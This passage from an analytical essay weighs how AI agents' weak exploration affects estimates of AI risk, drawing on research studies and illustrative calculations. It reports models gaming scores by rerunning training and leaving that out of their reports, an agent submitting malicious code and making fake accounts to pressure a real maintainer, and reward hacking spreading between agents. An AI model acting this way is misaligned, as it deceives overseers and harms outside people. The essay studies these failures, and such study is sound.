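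Poor judgment seems to have caused much of the under-exploration. An agent that thinks a small test has settled a question has no reason to test it again. Each agent could have a helper agent review its drafts. In about fifteen rounds of review, the helpers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised. But they also listed many minor problems, and the agents apparently couldn't tell which ones were fatal. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI tool, which recommended accepting early drafts.

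A second model made nearly the opposite mistake with its budget. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the table question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, it spent most of its time switching between hypotheses. It began testing one on a larger scale only after using most of its money, and the money ran out with nearly 100 hours left. Its paper was still poor. The agent needed to divide its budget better, and telling it to explore more would not have helped.

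The study covers only two questions and five runs, including pilots, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. It also required the agents to produce a paper, which may have pushed them toward reporting a negative result instead of starting over. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents committed early because they lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got locked into their first beliefs, but the early commitment itself is clear from the logs.

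### Rediscovering a human training method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent something that humans had already invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips used to train AI. The models had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that improves a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. They had no internet access.

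The standard for comparison was a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which neither model had seen. A model using this method attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message. It then recalculates how likely it would have been to write each part of its attempt had it known the feedback, and learns from the difference between the new and original probabilities.

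GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Sol's figure rises to 35% if we ignore that its technique slowed training. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it already knew.

When they got stuck, both models reran almost the same training and kept the better scores. This can make a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly from run to run, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. The reruns taught the models almost nothing new, so they look like a failure to explore. But the models' reasoning shows they knew the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its report, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. So at least part of this was a failure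 to report honestly, and the models may have been pursuing a high score quite persistently.

Skill was a problem too. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, apparently remembered the human method from their training data, so they didn't need to discover it, but they still failed to match it. Astra did best, with a partial version of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments went badly. That could be an exploration failure, since the agent abandoned a method known to work, but the agent could also have made a mistake in the implementation and had good reason to distrust the results.

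Owen and Bye describe these as early results, and they involve only one human method. The comparison also favors the human method more than it seems, because many research groups try many ideas and the successful ones are more likely to become well-known papers. A single agent was therefore compared with a winner from a large parallel search. The result is good evidence that these models couldn't replace that search on their own, but weaker evidence that they explore worse than a typical human researcher would in the same time.

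Other studies also find that agents have trouble choosing research directions. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent running the older GPT-5 beat the human baselines in only 1 of 15 evaluations, and its failures included impatience and overconfidence in weak hypotheses. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let agents choose their own questions. The agents repeatedly completed papers without research input from people, but AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality.

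### Research with quick and reliable feedback

Claude Opus 4.8, which failed on both unpublished questions, did very well in a setting that supplied much of the exploration for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had it look for ways to reduce ten known problems in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

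Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. An agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score from a separate program. It then posted the result to a forum and leaderboard that the other agents could read. Every attempt began in a fresh session, with a file recording what the agent had tried before. A bad idea therefore took up about half an hour and got a clear score, and the agents didn't have to keep a long history in their context.

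The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which human researchers submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. The 28 researchers averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. As Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. But the ability to run 150 attempts is much of what makes automated research useful in practice.

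The agents did this without exploring very widely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly as scores rose, and agents that explored more broadly didn't do better. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help either, even when each agent received a different one. With fast scoring, improving a reasonable first idea seems to have been enough.

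The ordinary runs may have missed better ideas. Two extra runs, which accepted only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently novel, matched or beat the ordinary runs on the main score. In separate behavioral tests, the novel method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy.

Outside checks also caught the kind of rerunning that Epoch AI found. Monitors identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

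Mathematics is another field where outside exploration works well. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

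The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, which is an excellent result when the problems are independent and a failure uses only computing time. People supplied breadth by choosing thousands of problems. The model must also have explored a great deal within its own reasoning, where it could try an approach and drop it without waiting for an experiment. These results show that a model can search very effectively when it can check its progress by thinking.

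Ordinary work inside an AI company is less tidy, and AI's share of it is growing quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work, so it doesn't show that Claude could have chosen the research directions alone.

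There is some evidence that Claude is getting better at those choices. Gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Anthropic's best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But according to the same summary, humans are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognizing dead ends, which are the choices that went wrong in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. An agent that is good at picking the next step can still fail to notice that it should abandon the project.

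### Whether bandit failures predicted slower growth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The table compares some of its results with those of exploration studies from around the same time.

| Date | Task length at 50% success | Exploration result |
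|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | About 4 minutes (Claude 3 Opus) | GPT-4 often abandons the best of five buttons |
| February 2026 | 14.5 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | Leading models score under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March |
| By June 2026 | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 commit early in the study published in August |

The first and last figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They imply at least a 240-fold increase, or nearly eight doublings, in a little over two years. The Next Web reports that the doubling time had fallen from about seven months to about four. GPT-4's failures with five buttons would have been a very poor basis for predicting that agents would soon stop improving.

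This is partly because METR's tasks require little of the ability that the bandit problems test. METR's tasks are mostly software and research engineering tasks with clear success criteria. As in the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent can learn a lot from one attempt, because a program that fails its tests usually fails them again.

The comparison also can't show that exploration had no effect. Task lengths might have grown faster if models had explored better, and models were getting better at exploring over the same period. The measurements have become less certain too. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated tests contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent cheating. Models are also much less reliable than the headline figures suggest. Claude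 Opus 4.6 had an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about an hour.

METR measured capability growth more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

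The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. So the exploration deficit evidently hasn't prevented rapid progress on such tasks, but it could still be slowing progress on others.

### Which research the deficit slows

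The compute and time each trial takes largely determine how well outside exploration can replace good choices by the agent. In the experiment with the small open models, testing 150 methods at half an hour each took about 75 GPU-hours. If each trial needed 1,000 GPUs for a week, the same search would take about 25 million GPU-hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner raise a similar concern about alignment research, since some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Small experiments can stand in for large ones only if their results reliably predict what happens at full scale.

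Weak feedback is a problem even when agents can run many trials. A thousand parallel agents can produce a thousand papers, but this doesn't help much if nobody can quickly tell which are good. AI reviewers may not be able to do this yet. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts went on to reject. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, so it is unclear whether the agents could have recognized a good paper. Work on open questions is even harder to judge, because an agent may have to change the question as it learns, and then the original scoring rule no longer applies.

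Poor exploration barely limits agents in work where each attempt takes few resources and a program can judge the result. This includes a lot of useful AI research, such as making code faster, tuning training methods and improving benchmark scores. One example is the competition to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. METR (2026) counted four records between late 2025 and early 2026 that credited an AI agent alongside a person. It called the agents' contributions relatively shallow. They included faster low-level code for particular calculations, and such gains still add up.

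A simple formula shows how much the remaining human work could limit the overall pace. If AI makes most research k times faster but leaves a share s of the original work at human speed, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

With s = 10% and k = 10, research goes about 5.3 times faster, and no value of k could make it more than 10 times faster. With s = 50%, the limit is 2 times. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that humans now make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That suggests s is small, but a few decisions can take up a large share of researchers' time, especially if each one requires weeks of experiments. Poor exploration can therefore limit how much research speeds up, while still allowing it to become several times faster.

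The ceiling may also rise as models improve. Clark describes a test in which an agent has to measure the thermal properties of an unknown material. It can design only four more experiments, and its simulator may be wrong in undisclosed ways. To succeed, it has to choose informative experiments and notice when the results don't fit the simulator. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, while the Claude 5.5 models needed their highest reasoning settings. A shortage of experiments alone therefore no longer reliably stops the best models. But this test gives the agent a fixed question with a correct answer, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had neither a fixed path nor a clear signal that they had reached the end.

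## Which dangers depend on exploration and how much to discount them

Poor exploration makes an agent less dangerous only when the agent has to find something out for itself. We can judge how much to discount each danger by asking how much of it would remain if agents never got better at exploring. Some dangers would remain almost entirely, because a person, a program or another agent has already done the exploring.

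| Danger | Who does most of the exploring | How much the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| People directing agents in cyberattacks | The attackers and their software | Little |
| Agents copying each other's cheating | The first agent to cheat | Little, except for the first agent |
| Agents overstepping the limits of a task | The agent, toward a goal that people set | Some |
| Long-run pursuit of power in unfamiliar surroundings | The agent | Most |

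### Attacks that people direct

In a criminal cyberattack, a person supplies the goal, so the agent doesn't need any of its own. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing what they want.

The agency followed this in November 2026 with *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports its main findings. Such attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers ran models inside software originally written to test an organization's defenses. This software searches exhaustively, learns from its failures immediately and costs little to run at scale. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness exploited, and it thought standard security practice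 would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

Exploring by exhaustive search takes very little judgment. It works here because the attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and can easily recognize a success. Exploration supplied from outside the model helps automated research under the same conditions. The attackers also rely partly on cheap open models, and several of the cheaper models tested in October and November scored below 6% on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody has reported which models the attackers used, but a model probably doesn't have to explore well to be useful to them.

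Anthropic expects that the software around a model will come to distinguish the riskiest attackers, because it lets them link the stages of an attack without human help. That software can supply persistence and variety that the model lacks.

Exhaustive searching is easy to detect. An attacker who needed to stay hidden would have to choose each attempt carefully, so an agent's poor exploration would matter more. But poor exploration offers almost no protection against the attacks that the NCSC describes.

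### Agents that overstep within a task

An agent can also cause harm while pursuing a goal that someone legitimately gave it. The clearest example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

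According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

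Nobody had suggested this route to the agent. AISI attributes the behavior partly to persistence and writes that the agent "kept searching for a way through". In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules, but the agent also overstepped when it had the instructions it needed.

The agent had to do some exploring to find a project to target and a way to get its code accepted. But the task gave it a goal, and its training presumably gave it a good idea of how such attacks work. Later agents needed to explore even less, because one agent had left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and materials, and others found and used them.

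*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how common this was. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six models in at most 8%.

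When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main explanation in their reasoning was a practical barrier, such as being unable to open an account. Poor exploration reduces harm in these cases because the agent can't find a way around the barrier. This protection will shrink as agents get better at finding other routes. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that better exploration may partly explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and why OpenAI's two newer models attacked more often than GPT-5.5.

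The remaining models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task's scope. Refusals on those grounds don't depend on poor exploration, so they could persist if exploration improved. But it is unclear how far to trust them, because the newer Claude models often suspected that the scenario was a test of alignment. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated.

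Mythos 5 had often claimed that the maintainer was a simulated character. If it had only lacked information, better exploration might have made it safer. To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the incident in a simulation. In the summary of earlier work that the model received, they inserted up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

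With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack made this much less frequent, but it still continued in three of 25 runs.

This is another knowing-doing gap. When Gemma calculated that it should try a new button but pressed a familiar one, the gap reduced its reward. Here the model could state why it should stop but kept going, so the gap removed a safeguard. An agent that fails to act on what it knows is therefore not always less dangerous.

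### Cheating that spreads by imitation

When agents work together, one agent's discovery can change what all the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent worked on a programming problem. In most experiments one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to work around the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

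Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, and the system automatically labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and tried three models, with 78 agents in each condition.

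| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents cheated 44% of the time if at least one neighbor had cheated, but only 2% of the time otherwise. Warnings from honest agents limited the share after three rounds to 12%.

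A group like this can discover a cheat even if each member explores badly. Suppose each of 256 agents has a 1% chance of finding a cheat on its own. If their attempts are independent, at least one will find it 92% of the time. Halving each agent's chance lowers that only to 72%. The 1% figure is plausible because 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. But the attempts are probably not fully independent, so the real chances are lower.

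When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 cheated. The 30 agents could evidently find the cheat themselves, and being told this changed whether they thought the system would accept it.

In other cases, agents probably learned a method from the example. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. The reviewer's label gave nearly all of these agents no reason to think cheating was allowed, but they could still learn from the code how to pass the test.

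These experiments don't show how often cheating would start by itself in real teams, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem. The cheating also didn't carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Long-run pursuit of power

Poor exploration offers the most protection against an agent that pursues power over a long period in unfamiliar surroundings. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early account of why an agent might do this, argues that capable systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with most goals. For example, more computers would help both a system that proves theorems and one that runs a factory.

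Carlsmith makes a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems that have advanced abilities, can make and carry out plans, and have "strategic awareness", a reasonably accurate understanding of what they could do with power over people and their environment. If such a system's goals conflict with people's, it may have a reason to seek power and resist correction.

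Information is useful for almost any goal. An agent that learns something before acting can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. So unless learning has a drawback, such as lost time or the risk that someone will notice, an agent that reasons well can't expect to do worse by learning first. It can expect to do better whenever some possible finding would change its choice. This applies whether the agent wants to prove theorems or gain power.

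An agent that stops exploring after a few tries lacks the persistence that pursuing power over the long run would usually require. A power-seeking agent would have to find out which systems it could reach, who was monitoring it and which of its plans would fail. Nobody would give it a list of options, and the results of an action might take months to appear. It also couldn't rely on making many attempts and keeping the best, because one visible failure might lead people to shut it down.

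An agent could pose this danger without exploring much itself. Companies may give it access to money, computers and sensitive systems for ordinary business reasons, so it wouldn't need to discover how to get them. Many copies of a model could share what each had learned. Broad knowledge from training might also make a new setting less unfamiliar to a model than it would be to a person. Still, current agents' early commitment is more reassuring about this danger than about any other.

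Better exploration wouldn't be a sign of dangerous goals, though, because information serves almost any goal. A careful research assistant would explore for the same reason an agent seeking power would.

### Harm from exploring too little

Some harm comes from under-exploration itself. A model that measures a block only once and builds a short tower does no damage, but the same habit could cause serious harm in medicine or engineering.

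Suppose a medical agent thinks a patient has a 70% chance of having condition A and a 30% chance of having condition B, and the two need different treatments. If it treats every such patient for A, it will be wrong 30% of the time. If it first orders a test that is right 90% of the time for either condition and follows the result, it will be wrong 10% of the time. Over 10,000 patients, the test would lead to 2,000 fewer wrong treatments. A doctor who skipped the test would harm only their own patients, but a widely used model could make the same mistake in thousands of clinics.

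An agent that settles on a wrong diagnosis of a technical fault can do similar damage. If it decides that a full disk crashed a server, it may skip checking other causes and delete files that people need. It doesn't need a hidden goal or even much persistence to do this.

More exploration doesn't always reduce accidents, because some ways of gathering information are dangerous. An agent can learn what a command does by reading the manual or by running it on a live database. Training that rewards discoveries regardless of side effects could make the second method more common. The safest agent would explore a lot when doing so is harmless and otherwise be very cautious.

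### Whether failures will be incoherent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a different reason to worry more about accidents and less about the pursuit of power. They asked whether models' errors are consistent, as they would be if a model steadily pursued a wrong goal, or vary randomly from one attempt to the next. They divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

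They use "incoherence" to mean the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, and all of it is bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time also has a squared error of 4, but its average answer is right, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

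Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also much more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the trend wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

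As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

That would lower the risk from long-run pursuit of power. But the measure compares separate attempts, and an agent can be steady within each attempt while varying between them. The models that Choi and colleagues tested chose one peer almost every time within a run, but the peer differed from run to run. An agent that committed early to whatever worked first would look incoherent on this measure, even if it then pursued its choice stubbornly.

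The July incident is a more worrying example. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions. If we count those runs as 1 and the rest as 0, the average is 0.21. The squared bias is then 0.04 and the variance 0.17, so about 79% of the error is variance. This applies the measure only roughly, since the runs weren't all identical, but the behavior would count as mostly incoherent. Yet the worst run involved a sustained effort to deceive a real person, and an agent can cause harm by being persistent in just one run.

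Hägele and colleagues also warn that consistent errors could come to dominate if developers train models on the wrong objective. They believe their own tasks didn't have this problem, but Mythos 5's training may have. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers, and every kind supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should have supported both conclusions. The researchers suspect that training favored reasoning that let the model finish its task, but they had little information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

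Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, which newer ones have superseded. Their result is a reason to put somewhat more weight on accidents, but it is weak evidence that a future agent couldn't pursue a harmful plan from beginning to end.

### Calculating a discount

A simple calculation can combine these judgments into a discount, the fraction by which the exploration deficit should lower an estimate of total risk. All the inputs below are invented to illustrate the method.

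The calculation starts from a risk estimate that assumes agents explore well. It divides this risk among three routes. Each route's dependence on exploration is the share of its risk that would disappear if agents still explored as poorly as they do today.

| Route | Share of risk (invented) | Dependence on exploration (invented) | Exposed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directing agents, and cheating that agents copy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
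| Agents overstepping within a task | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Long-run pursuit of power | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.35 |

So today's exploration deficit would remove 35% of the risk if it lasted. How much of the deficit will last depends on its cause. A sentence in the prompt can correct some mistaken beliefs, and training and memory are already supplying missing abilities. Weak pursuit of a goal might last longer, because a more capable model could still put little effort into its task.

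| Explanation | Probability (invented) | Deficit expected to remain (invented) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pursuit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Mistaken belief | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Ability limit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.26 |

On average, 26% of the deficit remains. The discount is therefore

0.35 × 0.26 = 0.091,

or about 9%. An estimated risk of 10% would fall to about 9.1%.

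The result depends heavily on how much of the deficit remains and how much of the risk comes from the pursuit of power, so the next table varies both. Its last column uses a second set of invented shares, in which the three routes account for 20%, 20% and 60% of the risk, so 70% of it is exposed.

| Deficit remaining | Discount with the original shares | Discount if pursuit of power carries most of the risk |
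|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.75% | 3.5% |
| 0.26 | 9.1% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 56% |
| 1 | 35% | 70% |

With the original shares, the discount can't exceed 35%, however badly agents explore, because the rest of the risk doesn't depend on exploration. Knowing why they explore badly would also help, because the discount would be 21% if the cause were weak pursuit, 7% if it were an ability limit and 3.5% if it were a mistaken belief.

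The calculation assumes that the protection shrinks in proportion to the deficit, but it could shrink faster. Suppose a harmful plan requires three separate discoveries and an agent has a 50% chance of making each one. It will make all three 12.5% of the time. If a moderate improvement in exploration raises each chance to 80%, the agent will make all three 51% of the time, and the plan will be about four times as likely to succeed.

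The calculation also leaves out the harm that under-exploration causes. Let h be the extra risk that today's full deficit would add through accidents such as wrong diagnoses, as a share of the original risk. The net discount is then

0.26 × (0.35 − h).

If h is 0.1, another invented figure, the discount falls from 9.1% to 6.5%. The discount disappears if h is 0.35, because the deficit then adds as much risk as it removes.

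Another mistake is to count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith originally put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. He reached the first figure by multiplying six probabilities, including a 65% chance that it will be possible to build systems with advanced planning and strategic awareness. Someone who doubts that AI will learn to explore in time may already have lowered that 65%. Discounting the final figure as well would lower the estimate twice for the same reason.

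### The case for a larger discount

People who favor a larger discount can point out that agents have improved most where feedback is quick and clear, as in games and software. Gaining power in the real world is open-ended, and an agent may get little feedback until it is too late to change its plan. Agents still abandon good ideas early when they work on open research questions, which are similarly open-ended and short on feedback. If progress on games and software carries over poorly, perhaps 80% of the exploration deficit that limits agents in gaining power will remain.

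Someone who expects broad automation to take decades may also favor a larger discount. If AI is that far from doing everything skilled people do, it may also be far from pursuing power effectively.

The point about feedback justifies a larger discount for the pursuit of power than for the other routes. But even if 80% of the deficit remained, the total discount would be only 28% with the original shares. A total discount above half would be justified only if the pursuit of power also accounted for most of the risk.

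A distant date for broad automation adds less to the case than it seems to. An agent could be dangerous long before it could do everything skilled people do, and obstacles other than exploration could explain the delay. Most importantly, developers would have more time to fix poor exploration, so someone who expects dangerous systems only in the late 2040s can't easily assume that those systems will explore as badly as 2026 systems do.

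### The case for a smaller discount

The best reason for a smaller discount is the rapid rise in the best ARC-AGI-3 scores over about six months, which owed a lot to better memory. Risk also depends more on the best agents than on typical ones. If only one model in ten explores well, people who want a persistent agent will use that one. Attackers and companies can also make up for a model's poor exploration by running many copies. And a model that explores very little in a test could be doing so deliberately.

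On this view, only about 5% of the deficit will remain when it matters, and the discount is below 2%. This view is hard to rule out, but it assumes that progress in games will carry over to settings with noisy results and no clear signal of success. GPT-6.1 Sol did very well on the games but still explored poorly when its measurements were noisy, at least at its lowest reasoning setting. Running many copies is also less useful to an agent that has to stay hidden, because each extra attempt makes detection more likely.

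Even a short-lived deficit lowers the risk while it lasts and gives people time to improve monitoring and security. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of the exposed risk arises in the next two years, while 60% of the deficit remains, and 70% arises later, when only 10% remains. The average share of the deficit remaining, weighted by risk, is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, which gives a discount of about 9% over the whole period. But the discount would be 21% for the first two years and only 3.5% after that, so a company deciding whether to deploy an agent for one year could reasonably use a much larger discount than a government planning for the next twenty years.
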